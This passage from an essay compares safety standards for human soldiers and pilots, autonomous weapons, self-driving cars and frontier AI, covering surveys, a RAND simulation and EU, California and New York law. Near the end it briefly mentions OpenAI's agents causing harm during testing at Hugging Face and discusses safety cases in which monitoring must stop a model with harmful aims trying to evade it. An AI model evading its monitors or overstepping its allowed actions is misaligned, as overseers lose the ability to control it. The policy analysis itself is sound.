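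American policy does not apply his test. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing. Most weapons that would choose and attack targets by themselves need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive sets no maximum error rate and does not require a person to approve each shot. The procedure is stricter than anything an individual recruit goes through, but much of it resembles the testing the Pentagon requires for any new weapon.

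In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not rule out such weapons permanently, but said that today's AI was not reliable enough and that, without proper oversight, they could not be trusted to show the critical judgement of highly trained professional troops. Amodei and Arkin therefore apply much the same standard, the conduct of human soldiers, and disagree mainly about what machines can do. Amodei's comparison is open to Arkin's complaint that it describes soldiers at their best. But armies have centuries of experience of how soldiers fail, and have officers, military police and courts to deal with those failures, whereas Amodei was describing a product his own company had tested and did not trust with the job.

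### How much safer do people want machines to be?

The public seems to ask for more than the law does. In a 2019 study, Peng Liu and his co-authors asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of road risk. Some judged the risk from self-driving cars, and others judged the risk from human drivers. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers for the same share of people to accept the risk. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than that of today's traffic.

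Waymo's own figures for injury crashes would meet the first test if the same ratio applied to injuries, but the insurers' figures for all reportable crashes would not. Neither set of figures shows close to a hundredfold improvement.

Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan studied why people want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers, in three experiments with 4,566 participants, published in 2021. One cause was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs better than a person. The other was that most people think they drive better than average. Someone who believes she has one crash in the time an average driver has four will see no benefit in a self-driving car that has two, even though crashes would fall by half if everyone used it. The researchers found these attitudes hard to change.

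Most drivers can be right to believe they are safer than average. Suppose that out of 100 drivers, 90 cause one crash each and ten reckless ones cause 21 each. The average is three crashes, and 90 of the drivers are safer than that. A sober, attentive driver may therefore be right to refuse a self-driving car that only matches the average. "Careful and competent" is a more sensible standard for her. In workshops that the Department for Transport commissioned in three parts of the UK, people accepted that standard more readily once they understood that it was higher than the average driver's.

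People may also demand safer machines because using them means giving up control. The engineer Chauncey Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from those imposed on them. Passengers already expect an airliner to be far safer than their own car, and a driver who gets into a robotaxi becomes a passenger. On this view, people are treating AI as they treat other things they don't control, with no special prejudice against it. Loss of control doesn't fully explain the demand, because a pedestrian has no more control over a human driver than over a computer.

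Also, most survey respondents have never used the cars they are asked about. Waymo's customers pay for millions of rides without waiting for a hundredfold improvement, which suggests that at least some people require less once they have a real choice.

High safety requirements can lead to more deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves simulated what would happen if America allowed self-driving cars when they were 10 per cent safer than human drivers, or waited until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. Across hundreds of simulated futures, allowing the cars earlier nearly always saved more lives within about 15 years, and it could save hundreds of thousands more over several decades.

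The result depends on the first cars getting better. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year where driverless cars did a tenth of the driving, cars that were 10 per cent safer would save 400 lives a year, and cars that were 90 per cent safer would save 3,600. If the early cars never improved and kept better ones off the road, a country that waited ten years for the better cars would catch up in total lives saved within 15 months of introducing them. Kalra and Groves assume, plausibly, that companies would go on improving cars already in use, so an early start would save lives in the first years and still lead to safer cars. Their argument also depends on the public tolerating the crashes along the way. It justifies accepting imperfect cars because each failure kills few people and engineers learn from it, so it doesn't apply to systems whose failures might not be survivable.

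### What frontier developers have to show

The stakes could be highest with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but the law requires less of their developers than of carmakers. The EU's AI Act is the strictest of the main laws. Since August 2025 it has required developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. It presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026. Many developers have also signed a voluntary code, under which they decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and send officials a report explaining why a new model meets that limit. This resembles a safety case, but the developer sets the limit and no official has to approve the model before release. Stricter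 duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

California's law, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. A breach can cost up to a million dollars, which is very little for companies of this size. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Legislators first passed a version that banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the European rule for cars, but the amended act drops that ban.

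| | Airline pilot | Driverless car under the UN regulation | Frontier model in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before starting work | Exams, simulator checks, medical certificate | Safety case, simulation, track and road tests | Published framework and report on the model |
| Required level of safety | Set tests and medical limits | At least that of a competent and careful driver | Thresholds the developer chooses |
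| Who decides | Licensing authority | Approval authority | The developer |
| Checks afterwards | Repeated tests and medicals | Monitoring and reporting in service | Incident reports |

A developer can fairly object that the table compares jobs that aren't alike. Most people use a general model to write letters or fix spreadsheets, and nobody needs a licence to do either. If a company puts the same model in a car or a medical device, the company has to follow the rules for that product. Developers can also be sued, and they test their models far more than the law requires.

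This answers the comparison for everyday uses, but not for the dangers the new laws address. California defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people in a single incident, for instance through a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. A model could do that kind of harm without being part of a regulated product. Approval at the point of sale would also come too late for a model that does harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. California does require developers to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but the developers assess those risks themselves.

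Governments can also step in without a specific law, as the US Commerce Department did when it ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. This power is much like an aviation authority's power to ground aircraft, except that an airline knows beforehand what standard its aircraft must meet and can prepare evidence that they meet it.

Some of the pressure for stricter rules now comes from AI companies. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters. When safety promises are voluntary, a company that stops work until it can show that its model is safe may lose its place to a less careful rival. A law requiring every developer to have a safety case would remove the advantage of skipping it.

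Such a safety case would be much harder to write than a carmaker's. It would have to show that thieves couldn't steal the weights, that employees couldn't misuse the model to gain power, and that the model had no harmful aims or couldn't act on them. Suppose a regulator accepted a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe from a model's own aims, and the best tests left a 5 per cent chance that it had dangerous ones. The developer would then have to show that its monitoring and restrictions had at least an 80 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe if the model was dangerous and trying to evade them. There is no accepted way to establish either the 5 per cent or the 80 per cent figure, and a 1 per cent limit is extremely lenient by the standards of other industries.

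The claim that frontier AI faces the weaker standard is therefore right about approval before use and limits on risk set by outsiders, though not about every use of AI. The chemical industry provides the clearest contrast. HSE limits how often a plant may be expected to have an accident that kills 50 people. California uses almost the same number of casualties to define a catastrophe, but lets each AI developer decide what likelihood of catastrophe is acceptable.
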